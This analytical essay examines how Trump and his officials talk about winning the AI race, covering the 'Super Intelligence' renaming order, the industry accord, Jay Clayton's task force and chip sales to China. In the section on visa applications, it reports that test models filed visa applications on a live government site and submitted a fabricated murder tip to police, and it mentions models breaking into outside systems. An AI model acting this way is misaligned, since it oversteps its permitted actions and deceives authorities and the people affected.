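The three orders he signed that day were more modest than "whatever it takes". They covered exporting American AI, ideological bias in the government's own tools, and building data infrastructure, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders to Boost Industry, Block Bias*.

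Two months later, at the UN General Assembly, he said that AI could be one of the great things ever but also dangerous. He proposed using it to check that countries were not making biological weapons, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part.

### Three weeks in September 2026

Trump said the most about the AI race in September 2026, when people inside the AI companies were asking for it to slow down. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the company and OpenAI of playing with people's lives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected progress could continue to recursive self-improvement, and worried that nobody was ready for the consequences. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of a slower pace. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported more controlled development.

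A reporter asked Trump on 10 September whether he worried that AI could lead to human extinction. He said he wasn't worried at all. According to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile Pro TV, he worried instead that America would end up in "a very bad position" if it didn't win the AI race. The broadcaster quoted him in translation, so his English words may have been slightly different. He added that America was about a year ahead of China and that this lead was important.

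That answer rules out one of the two existential readings, because Trump said he does not think AI itself threatens humanity. He said the worry was the race with China. Vance had answered Douthat in much the same way, but he imagined Americans enslaved, while Trump's "very bad position" could mean anything from lost exports to lost sovereignty.

Three days later, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump told reporters that America had to keep its technological edge because "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that the authorities could put guardrails on AI, but said "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never materialise, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*.

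Trump used the line again in his UN speech on 22 September, where he also announced that he preferred a new name for AI. "Whoever wins AI, whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligent wins," he said, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. He claimed that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and predicted that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution or the internet. He also rejected what he called the "globalist scheme to control AI". Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier.

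At a White House event on 29 September, Trump said that America was beating China and everybody else, and that a country in this race would be either the winner or the loser, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets. The newspaper noted that he gave no deadline or terms for the competition. Without either, nobody can know when America or China has won.

Trump was clearer about how America could lose by over-regulating itself. In June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he wrote that the United States led the world because of its talented industry and "because we refuse to stifle this innovation" with burdensome rules. He used "stifle" again at the UN, at the White House on 29 September and in China in November. Vance had described a similar danger in Paris.

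### How far ahead is America?

Trump didn't say what he was measuring when he spoke of a one-year gap. He could have meant the best models, the supply of advanced chips, or his advisers' guess about the laboratories' unreleased work. Most public estimates put the gap in models at less than a year.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of capability. It measures the gap as the time between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model first matching it. Epoch found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. By this measure, Trump's figure is well above average, but China has at times been that far behind.

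The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that outside estimates put the best open models roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This gap indicates how soon anyone can download capabilities that only a few companies now control. It is only a partial guide to how far behind China is, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but China also has closed models and other countries release open ones. The four-month estimate of May 2026 that Chan and colleagues cite is at the low end of that range.

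These figures have weaknesses that could favour Trump's claim. They cover only released models, and American companies held back some of their best systems in 2026, including the full version of Anthropic's Mythos. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, so a model that matches another's scores may be worse at unfamiliar work. And the estimates from 2025 were nine months old when he spoke. But China may have unreleased models too. A one-year lead is possible, but six months is a better guess for released models.

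Biden's officials gave larger figures. Raimondo put the lead at a couple of years in December 2023. She and Trump may have been measuring different things, but if both were roughly right, the lead halved in under three years.

Exaggerating America's lead weakens Trump's case against slowing down. If the country is a year ahead, its companies could spend several months on safety and still be in front, as Buchanan had wanted, whereas a four-month pause might use up a four-month lead. Trump claimed the long lead and rejected the slowdown in the same month. He could answer that a lead is easier to lose than to win back, but he has not made that argument.

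### The renaming order

Trump objected to the word "artificial" before he ordered agencies to use the new name. At the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025, he said he couldn't stand the word because the technology wasn't artificial but "pure genius", and asked whether somebody could change it. At the UN in 2026, he argued that the word made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump then offered his followers on Truth Social a choice between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. After signing the order, he told reporters that artificial intelligence was "like fake news" and that he would now call the media "artificial news", according to Business Today.

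He signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September. It has three working parts, which Hindustan Times printed in full:

1. **The reason.** Trump wrote that today's frontier systems far exceed what anybody envisioned when scientists first spoke of artificial intelligence. They do more than imitate human intelligence, he wrote, because they "increasingly amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity".
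2. **The rule.** Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows, but they don't have to alter old regulations, contracts or grants.
3. **The definition.** Kratsios had 60 days to propose a new one to the president, together with an assessment of whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI, which applies to SI in the meantime, and any changes to other laws that would follow.

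The 60 days ended on 28 November. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be made public. If Congress adopted a definition limited to frontier models, federal law would distinguish them from spam filters for the first time. A definition as broad as the present one would change only the name.

Trump told Kratsios to write a definition reflecting the capabilities in the first part of the order, which are ways of helping people. A definition that followed this instruction faithfully would describe an excellent tool. Many researchers use "superintelligence" in a different sense, and worry that such a system wouldn't need human ingenuity or take much notice of human wishes.

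The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in the same month by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Its sponsors want to prevent such AI from existing, while Trump believes that America already has "Super Intelligence" and is selling it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Trump signed his order five days after Casar introduced the House version.

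The new name is poor evidence that Trump expects superintelligence. He changed the name because he disliked the old one, and he let an online poll choose between the new one and a synonym. He had also said "whoever wins AI wins" nine days before he put "SI" into the same sentence at the UN, so the new term did not make his claim any stronger. He also had a political reason for the change. The poll that Hindustan Times cited on stricter guardrails found that 73% of respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

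He may still expect superintelligence. He meets the heads of the companies trying to build it, and in the order he wrote of capabilities that "continue to improve". But a president who took the researchers' idea seriously would have reason to reserve the word for it, rather than apply it to everything from chatbots to spam filters. His officials would now need another name for AI that might give one country a permanent lead.

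### The White House accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders at the White House, and six of them signed a one-page agreement with him. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

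- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they don't break into computer systems in ways nobody intended;
- an internal team that tests whether the controls work and sees that people fix what doesn't;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who tests the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports.

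The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." The text leaves room for turning the four layers into law later, and Amodei called it only "a start". Arnold & Porter think it could have legal effects even now, because a company that signed and then ignored its promises might face a claim for deceptive practices, or trouble with the Securities and Exchange Commission if it had misled investors.

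Trump's accord calls for much more than Biden's 2023 reporting rule, including outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it. Huang defended it by saying that trust and innovation did not conflict, because "Safety is how trust is earned." In 2024, Jake Sullivan had said nearly the same about Biden's safeguards.

The first layer is the most relevant to Trump's view of the race. The companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer, and Trump signed a document that called on the companies to make sure it didn't happen again. So he accepts that AI can do harm nobody ordered, whatever he said about extinction. The document also called for outside audits, which take time. If he had believed that a few months could decide who wins everything, he might have hesitated to ask this of America's leading laboratories when China's had signed nothing. He gave up little by signing, however, since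 each company can decide how long its own audits take.

### "Almost completely good"

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in a post quoted by Eastern Eye. On 19 November he raised the subject in Shenzhen, China, at a meeting that Xi Jinping chaired during the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies.

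The Daily Jagran (2026) reports Trump as saying that Americans had invented SI and that it was bringing "extraordinary prosperity and growth for people all around the globe". "It's almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements," he said, and he wanted to manage them very carefully. He again opposed any globalist regulation that might stifle it.

Trump was proud to call America the world leader, but in this passage he didn't mention winners or losers, and he described the benefits as going to everybody. That is a strange way to describe a contest in which the loser loses everything. He may only have been polite, since he was Xi's guest and hoped to sign trade agreements with others at the table. His mention of "bad elements" was a small concession to the people who had alarmed him in 2024 and whom he had dismissed in September. He didn't say whether he meant faults in the technology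 or the people who misuse it.

By the end of November, Trump was talking mostly about the name. On 28 November he complained on Truth Social that Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* never used "Super Intelligence", and predicted that the term would "always win out over Artificial Intelligence" (Trump, 2026).

### What does the winner win?

Trump did not specify what the winner would win when he said "Whoever wins AI wins". He could have meant the economy, the next war, or everything, forever. His other remarks partly clarify this.

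In Trump's account, the winner in AI gets "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which he set as his aim for America in the Action Plan. The winner also takes the lead in something bigger than the industrial revolution, though other countries share in the prosperity.

Trump has said that a country that loses the AI race would be in "a very bad position" and would live on a planet run by its adversaries' algorithms. He has also said that there is no second place, so any country that doesn't win is the loser.

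He has not said how long any of this would last. The industrial revolution is a poor precedent for a permanent victory. Britain industrialised first and became the richest large economy in the world, but the United States and Germany, which industrialised later, overtook it in industrial output within about a century.

There is still a serious case for taking Trump at his word. He said on 13 and 22 September that whoever wins AI wins, and on 29 September that nobody can come second. The repetition is some evidence that he meant it, and he has never used a phrase like "the metric is market share", as his own adviser did. He also said these things while rejecting a slowdown that the heads of several leading American laboratories supported. He may believe that AI decides which country comes out on top without having thought about takeoffs or recursive self-improvement.

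Trump says such things about many other contests. At a bitcoin conference in July 2024, he warned that if America didn't embrace bitcoin technology, China would, and would dominate. In November 2025 he wrote that a Supreme Court case about his tariffs was "literally, LIFE OR DEATH for our Country", and that without a victory America would be virtually defenceless. That is stronger than anything he has said about AI. The Court ruled against him in February 2026, and he announced new tariffs under a different law the same day. When Trump says everything depends on a contest, he may still expect to carry on if he loses.

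If Trump would say "whoever wins, wins" about AI whether or not he thought the result would be permanent, we can learn very little from it about which he thinks. Better evidence would be a claim he makes about AI but not about tariffs or bitcoin, such as a description of what China could do to America with better AI, or a date after which catching up would be impossible. A reporter gave him a good opportunity to make such a claim on 10 September, and he answered with "a very bad position".

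Trump made these claims openly, which is also evidence against the decisive reading, but only weak evidence. A president who believed it would have good reason to keep quiet in front of Beijing, but Trump is not known for discretion.

It is also unclear what Trump would sacrifice to win. He has said "whatever it takes," but he has offered only to drop regulations he already disliked and to accept a risk of extinction he says he doesn't worry about, neither of which is a sacrifice for him.

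Trump evidently thinks AI is enormously important and that America must be first in it. His line about adversaries' algorithms is about more than economics, and "no second place", if he meant it literally, implies a loss America could not recover from. More likely, he talks this way about any contest he cares about. His calm reaction to DeepSeek and his account of a prosperity that everyone shares are hard to reconcile with a belief that coming second would be final.

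## Cabinet, intelligence and defence officials under Trump

Trump says there is no second place in AI, but he has not explained what harm losing would do. Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence and, since 4 October 2026, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, says that coming second would increase the dangers America faces from its adversaries. That is a more serious concern than losing market share, but Clayton has not said that America could never recover.

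### "The risk of not being first"

Clayton gave his reasons to the *Wall Street Journal* on 3 October, the day before Trump confirmed his appointment. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He added that not being first "increases the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries", and that America could deal with those risks better if it was first.

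Clayton spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator, and he talks about AI in terms of risk, as a regulator talks about a bank. He says the risks rise if America is second and fall if it is first. A country in second place would be in more danger, but presumably it could still defend itself. The word "unidentified" leaves room for something worse, which could include a permanent Chinese advantage, but it is broad enough to cover almost anything.

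His argument works better for the danger that China will use AI to break into American networks than for the danger that nobody will be able to control the most capable systems. Having better AI first gives America time to repair its networks. The control problem would be the same whichever country built the systems, and being first helps only if the leader uses its time to make them safe. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

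Clayton's remarks are also weaker evidence than his job title suggests. He had run the intelligence agencies for only two months, and he was partly repeating his instructions, since he told the newspaper that Trump had insisted the new force ensure American primacy. Intelligence chiefs traditionally stay out of policy to avoid suspicion that they fit their assessments to it. Clayton now has to assess the danger from America's rivals while running a policy that depends on that assessment.

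### No pause

Clayton had already told CNBC on 30 September that "super intelligence is a national security issue". He rejected a pause in developing more advanced models because other countries would carry on. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports.

He said this the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". He was almost certainly using the new official name, so he meant that AI is a national security issue, as Biden's officials had also said. His statement is not evidence that he expects machines far more capable than humans.

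In the same interview, Clayton compared AI with aviation. He said the country had promoted flying and safety together, and that he had done the same with investment and investor protection at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He thought the government could handle harm from AI with existing laws, including consumer protection and product liability laws.

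Clayton's comparison with aviation supports more regulation than he seems to want. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner in the United States until the government has certified the design, whereas AI companies face no such requirement. America was also first in aviation, then fell behind and recovered. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but when America entered the First World War in 1917, European designs were so far ahead that American pilots fought mostly in French and British planes. Clayton was talking about safety rules, not races, so this history is little evidence of his beliefs. It does show that the first country to develop a technology of great military importance has not always stayed ahead.

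### Four rivals

Clayton returned to CNBC on 16 October, the day after the force's first meeting. He said America was competing in AI with China and also with Russia, Iran and North Korea, which he thought had significant technical abilities. "We need to stay ahead of them," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

Judging by his list, Clayton seems to be worried about what hostile states can do with AI, whichever of them is ahead. The list includes Iran and North Korea, and hardly anybody expects either to build AGI before America does. But both have capable hackers, who could do a lot of damage with AI well short of AGI. If Clayton thought the first country to reach AGI would win everything, he would probably have talked only about China.

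In the same interview, Clayton said that AI "amplifies" existing threats to computer networks, and that these threats extend to water, electricity, communications and defence. He also warned that anybody can use open models for good or "nefarious" purposes once a developer has released them. The AI Action Plan had encouraged companies to release such models, and Sacks had wanted more of them. Clayton didn't propose restricting them, but he described them as a danger, while Trump's technology advisers had talked about them mainly as a way to compete.

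Clayton was also worried about theft. That month the FBI had arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed unreleased research. According to Asianet Newsable, he said the case showed how far people would go to take the lead away from America. He did not say that a foreign government was behind it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

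Trump said in September that he would model his AI force on the Space Force, a permanent branch of the armed forces, but the body he created is a committee with a 120-day mandate. The mandate began on 15 October, when the committee adopted its charter at its first official meeting, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. By that count, it ends on 12 February 2027.

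Clayton chairs the force, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Vance and Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Bessent as a member. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state under George W. Bush, take part from outside the government.

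The White House has released few details of the charter, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from the press. The force must send Trump a report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. It will look at dangers to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. It will also review how companies report breaches and hacks, and consider whether the law should require them to.

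Reporters have not listed a Chinese lead in AI among the force's subjects. Its members could discuss one under cybersecurity, and because the intelligence chief runs the force, it may well produce classified work. But Trump set it up to keep America first, and its published tasks are mostly about what AI might do to Americans.

At the first meeting, the members divided up the work:

- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which will design a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
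- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are in charge of carrying out the accord that six companies signed in September.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the Labor Department will receive findings on jobs. Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* reports, based on a White House account of the meeting, that the task force's members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

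They also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. It will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third is the closest the force has come to addressing whether people can keep control of advanced AI.

Sacks will lead the force's main study of the danger, drawing on experts who include Nobel laureates. He has thought about the subject more than most politicians have, but in August 2025 he argued that forecasts of runaway AI had failed. Clayton, who worries mainly about adversaries and infrastructure, may therefore rely on a technology adviser's view of where AI is going.

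### Visa applications and a false murder tip

The force issued its first public demand on 9 October, before it had formally met. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's live website in August 2025, and another in May 2026. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

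Anthropic also disclosed a case in Philadelphia. During a test on 18 July 2026, another Claude model found a website asking for information about an unsolved murder, invented a claim that someone matching a description had been near the scene, and submitted it. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

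Clayton and his three vice chairs responded by warning the whole industry that companies had to disclose such incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with the authorities, and that this process was "not optional". TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report, says the statement also called this a critical national security duty. The four officials wrote that they would not tolerate delays but named no penalty. Clayton later told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

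It isn't clear that companies had to obey the warning. Under its charter, the force is supposed to consider whether reporting should be legally required, which suggests it wasn't yet. But the warning went further than the September accord in other ways, because it covered companies that had signed nothing and did not offer them a choice. It also shows that these officials, two of them responsible for intelligence and defence technology, will treat a mistake by an American model as a security matter even when, as in both cases, no foreign rival is involved.

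The Justice Department set up its own task force under a memorandum dated 13 October. It is meant to protect American leadership in AI from "compromise" and to stop foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from misusing the technology, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will coordinate prosecutions and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The memorandum is about protecting a lead that America already has, because prosecutors can punish theft and fraud but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from building a better model through its own work.

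Some Democrats doubt that any of this will last. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the force had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public-relations exercise. The force's mandate ends in February, which gives their doubts some support. The end date also seems a little odd given Trump's claim that nobody can afford to lose the race, though he could extend the mandate at any time.

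### Wright's Manhattan Project

In March 2025, Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). The comparison suggests much higher stakes than anything Clayton has said. Trump used the same comparison eight months later to launch the Genesis Mission, but he applied it to a programme of scientific research rather than to the race.

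The comparison to the Manhattan Project is natural for an energy secretary, because his department grew partly out of that project and runs Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He may have meant only that the country needed a huge and urgent effort. Taken more literally, the comparison suggests that the first country to succeed will have a weapon that others cannot counter, at least for a few years.

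In the same month, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two other technology executives published a paper warning against this way of thinking. They argued that a congressional commission's November 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumed America's rivals would accept a lasting imbalance of power. They expected China to attack or sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They thought the threat of sabotage would stop any country from building superintelligence alone, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

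Several experts at RAND, a research institute that has long worked on nuclear strategy, thought this too optimistic. Cloud computing spreads the work over many places, so there may be no single site to disable. Governments struggled to find out how close their rivals were to a nuclear bomb, and software would be easier to hide.

If the RAND experts are right, sabotage offers less protection against a rival reaching AGI first, and a Chinese project could succeed before Washington knew how close it was. That would make Wright's comparison more worrying, but he gave no sign that he had this in mind. His short phrase reached the public without an explanation, so it is not enough to show that he thinks a lead in AGI would be decisive.

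### Bessent on Beijing

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has talked more about coexisting with China than about losing to it. In November 2026 he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. The understanding is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer, since a person who only carries out a machine's instructions could count as "involved".

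Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* reports that Bessent has also said America and China need to cooperate to prevent technological accidents and misunderstandings, despite fundamental differences and continuing competition. He sounded like Sullivan, who expected the two countries to live alongside each other as major powers. Bessent did not describe in either statement what America would lose if China pulled ahead, and he had good reason not to, since he was speaking for a government in the middle of negotiations.

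### Graver than the technology advisers?

Clayton takes a graver view of a Chinese lead than Krishnan, who said the metric was market share, or Kratsios, who defined winning as adoption. Clayton described more danger from hostile states, while the other two mostly described losing customers and influence. Kratsios also worried about adversaries exploiting holes in American software, which narrows the difference. Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, called winning "non-negotiable" in July 2025, citing prosperity as well as security.

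Clayton differs most from Sacks on slowing down. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and do so, while Clayton thought no American should want a pause. They were talking about slightly different things, since Sacks meant companies choosing to slow down and Clayton meant a halt to more advanced models. Still, Clayton gave other countries' behaviour as his reason, while Sacks mentioned China only in passing.

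Clayton's statements on the five questions fit the security-loss reading. He uses the official term "Super Intelligence" but hasn't described AGI. He thinks that if America came second, it would lose some of its ability to protect itself, especially its networks and infrastructure. He has not said whether it could recover, though he describes a risk that "increases" rather than a defeat. He plainly considers second place bad, and worse than Krishnan does, but hasn't called it intolerable.

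Clayton has been less clear about what he would give up to avoid it. By ruling out a pause, he accepts the risks of continuing, but he also expects AI companies to report their failures, and he told CNBC that "We have to lead and lead responsibly." He wants rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Those institutions mostly try to ensure that banks and markets can survive large losses. Their approach is a sensible model for dangers that a country can absorb, but he would need a different one if he thought the country could not recover from a single loss.

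## Whether conduct matched the words: chip sales, talks with China and the use of force

Decisions about chips, diplomacy and force are a better test of what a government believes than statements are, because Clayton and other officials can call second place dangerous without giving anything up. A government that thinks a rival's AGI would be decisive should accept heavy losses in chip sales and serious quarrels with allies to prevent it, and should at least consider threatening the rival's AI projects.

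A government that sells its rival powerful chips for a modest fee probably doesn't expect those chips to decide who dominates the world. A refusal to sell is harder to interpret, because the government might fear permanent defeat or only better missiles and more hacking. Officials also disagree with one another and listen to lobbyists, so a decision can reflect who won an argument in Washington more than what the president thinks.

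### Biden's controls and the diffusion rule

In October 2022, Biden banned sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just under the limits, and a year later Biden banned those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which Biden did not ban. It calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is better at running AI models than at training them.

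He took his most ambitious step in January 2025, a week before leaving office, with what officials called the AI diffusion rule. It sorted the world into three groups:

- Eighteen close allies, such as Britain and Japan, could buy almost freely.
- Most other countries, including friendly ones such as Poland, Israel and Switzerland, could buy roughly 50,000 top chips each through 2027, and more if they met security conditions.
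- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none.

The diffusion rule is the best evidence in either administration's conduct for something like the decisive reading. Biden was willing to lose sales and goodwill by rationing chips to friendly countries so that China couldn't get them through third countries. The rule also fits Axios's report that his officials said in private that nothing mattered except keeping China from getting there first. But companies had until May 2025 to comply, so Biden left Trump to deal with most of those losses. Concern about Chinese weapons and codebreaking could also explain the rule.

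Trump's Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It did not formally withdraw the rule until 16 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

### From the H20 to the H200

Trump was at first stricter than Biden about the H20. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted sales to China in April 2025 and let Nvidia resume them three months later. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

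In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at a precision common in training. Nvidia's published specifications list about 990 trillion calculations a second for the H200 and 148 trillion for the H20.

| Date | Decision | Best Nvidia AI chip China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden bans the top chips | A800, then H800 |
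| October 2023 | Biden bans the slower versions | H20 |
| April 2025 | Trump halts H20 sales | Nothing comparable |
| July 2025 | Trump reverses himself | H20 |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales | H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Trump restricts rented computing power abroad | H200, with a licence |

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed each application individually, subject to security conditions. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, brings them to the United States, pays a 25% tariff, and then ships them to China. The chips probably go through the United States because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

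By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a House committee, as reported in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved chips include 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has linked all four companies to the Chinese military. The approved total is almost 18 times what Biden's diffusion rule would normally have allowed Poland.

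Far fewer chips arrived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by May. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at a guessed price of $30,000 each. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them but did not say why.

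### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the thinking on CNBC in July 2025, just after the H20 reversal. He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that America should sell the Chinese enough for their developers to get "addicted" to the American technology stack. The argument behind this has three steps:

1. Developers write software for the chips they have, and moving it to another company's chips is slow and expensive.
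2. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which will earn money, improve its chips and eventually sell them abroad.
3. So America should sell chips good enough to keep Chinese customers but not good enough to let them catch up.

Trump made the second point himself on 20 November 2026. He told reporters that "China makes chips too" and that if America didn't sell them chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He added that he would be fine with selling China none. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* is sympathetic to tighter controls, but calls the risk of handing Huawei a protected home market the strongest argument against them.

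It is hard to get China addicted to American chips when Beijing knows about the plan and can decide who buys them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Judging by the chips in Hong Kong, the same thing seems to have happened with the H200, because Beijing wanted to depend less on American technology even while Chinese companies were short of computing power.

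Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 as the Chinese built their own chips, though he said they were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He meant this to be reassuring, but if China is that far behind, the good chips America sells it are harder for it to replace.

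### What the chips could do

The critics' main point is about computing power, and some rough arithmetic shows why they worry. The time *T* that it takes to train a model is

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times p \times u}$$

where *C* is the number of operations the training needs, *N* the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each chip and *u* the share of that speed a company achieves in practice. Suppose *C* is $10^{26}$, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a model. An H200 manages about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and 40% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption.

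- With 10,000 chips, which is about what several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained by November, training takes around 290 days.
- With the 75,000 chips approved for Alibaba, it takes 39 days.
- With the 150,000 approved for Tencent, it takes 19 days.

The real times would be longer, because companies need many of their chips to serve customers and it is hard to make 150,000 of them work together on one model. Still, a laboratory that needs nine months for each attempt will learn much more slowly than one that needs six weeks. The licences could have moved Chinese companies from the slower pace to the faster one, and Beijing was the main reason they did not.

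Gregory Allen, who analysed Biden's national security memorandum at CSIS and now runs his own research firm, is worried about the Chinese military. He told NPR in *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China, and that some were at military AI research organisations. He said both governments regarded the technology as "foundational to the future of military superiority". His argument about a loss of security holds even if nobody ever builds AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that his company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them.

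### Could somebody who fears a decisive loss sell chips?

The sales fit the economic reading best. Lutnick justified them as a way to keep customers, much as Krishnan spoke of market share, and the government took a percentage. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which the federal government spends in less than an hour. That would have been far too little to accept for computing power if officials had believed it might soon decide who rules the world.

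Someone who does believe this could still defend the sales. If AGI is ten or more years away, China's own chip industry will matter more than today's chips. China's dependence on American chips could also give America leverage, because America could cut off the supply just as the race became critical, although chips that China already had would keep working for years. And America needs Chinese rare earths to build its own hardware, so selling some chips might be justified if it secures a trade truce that keeps the minerals coming.

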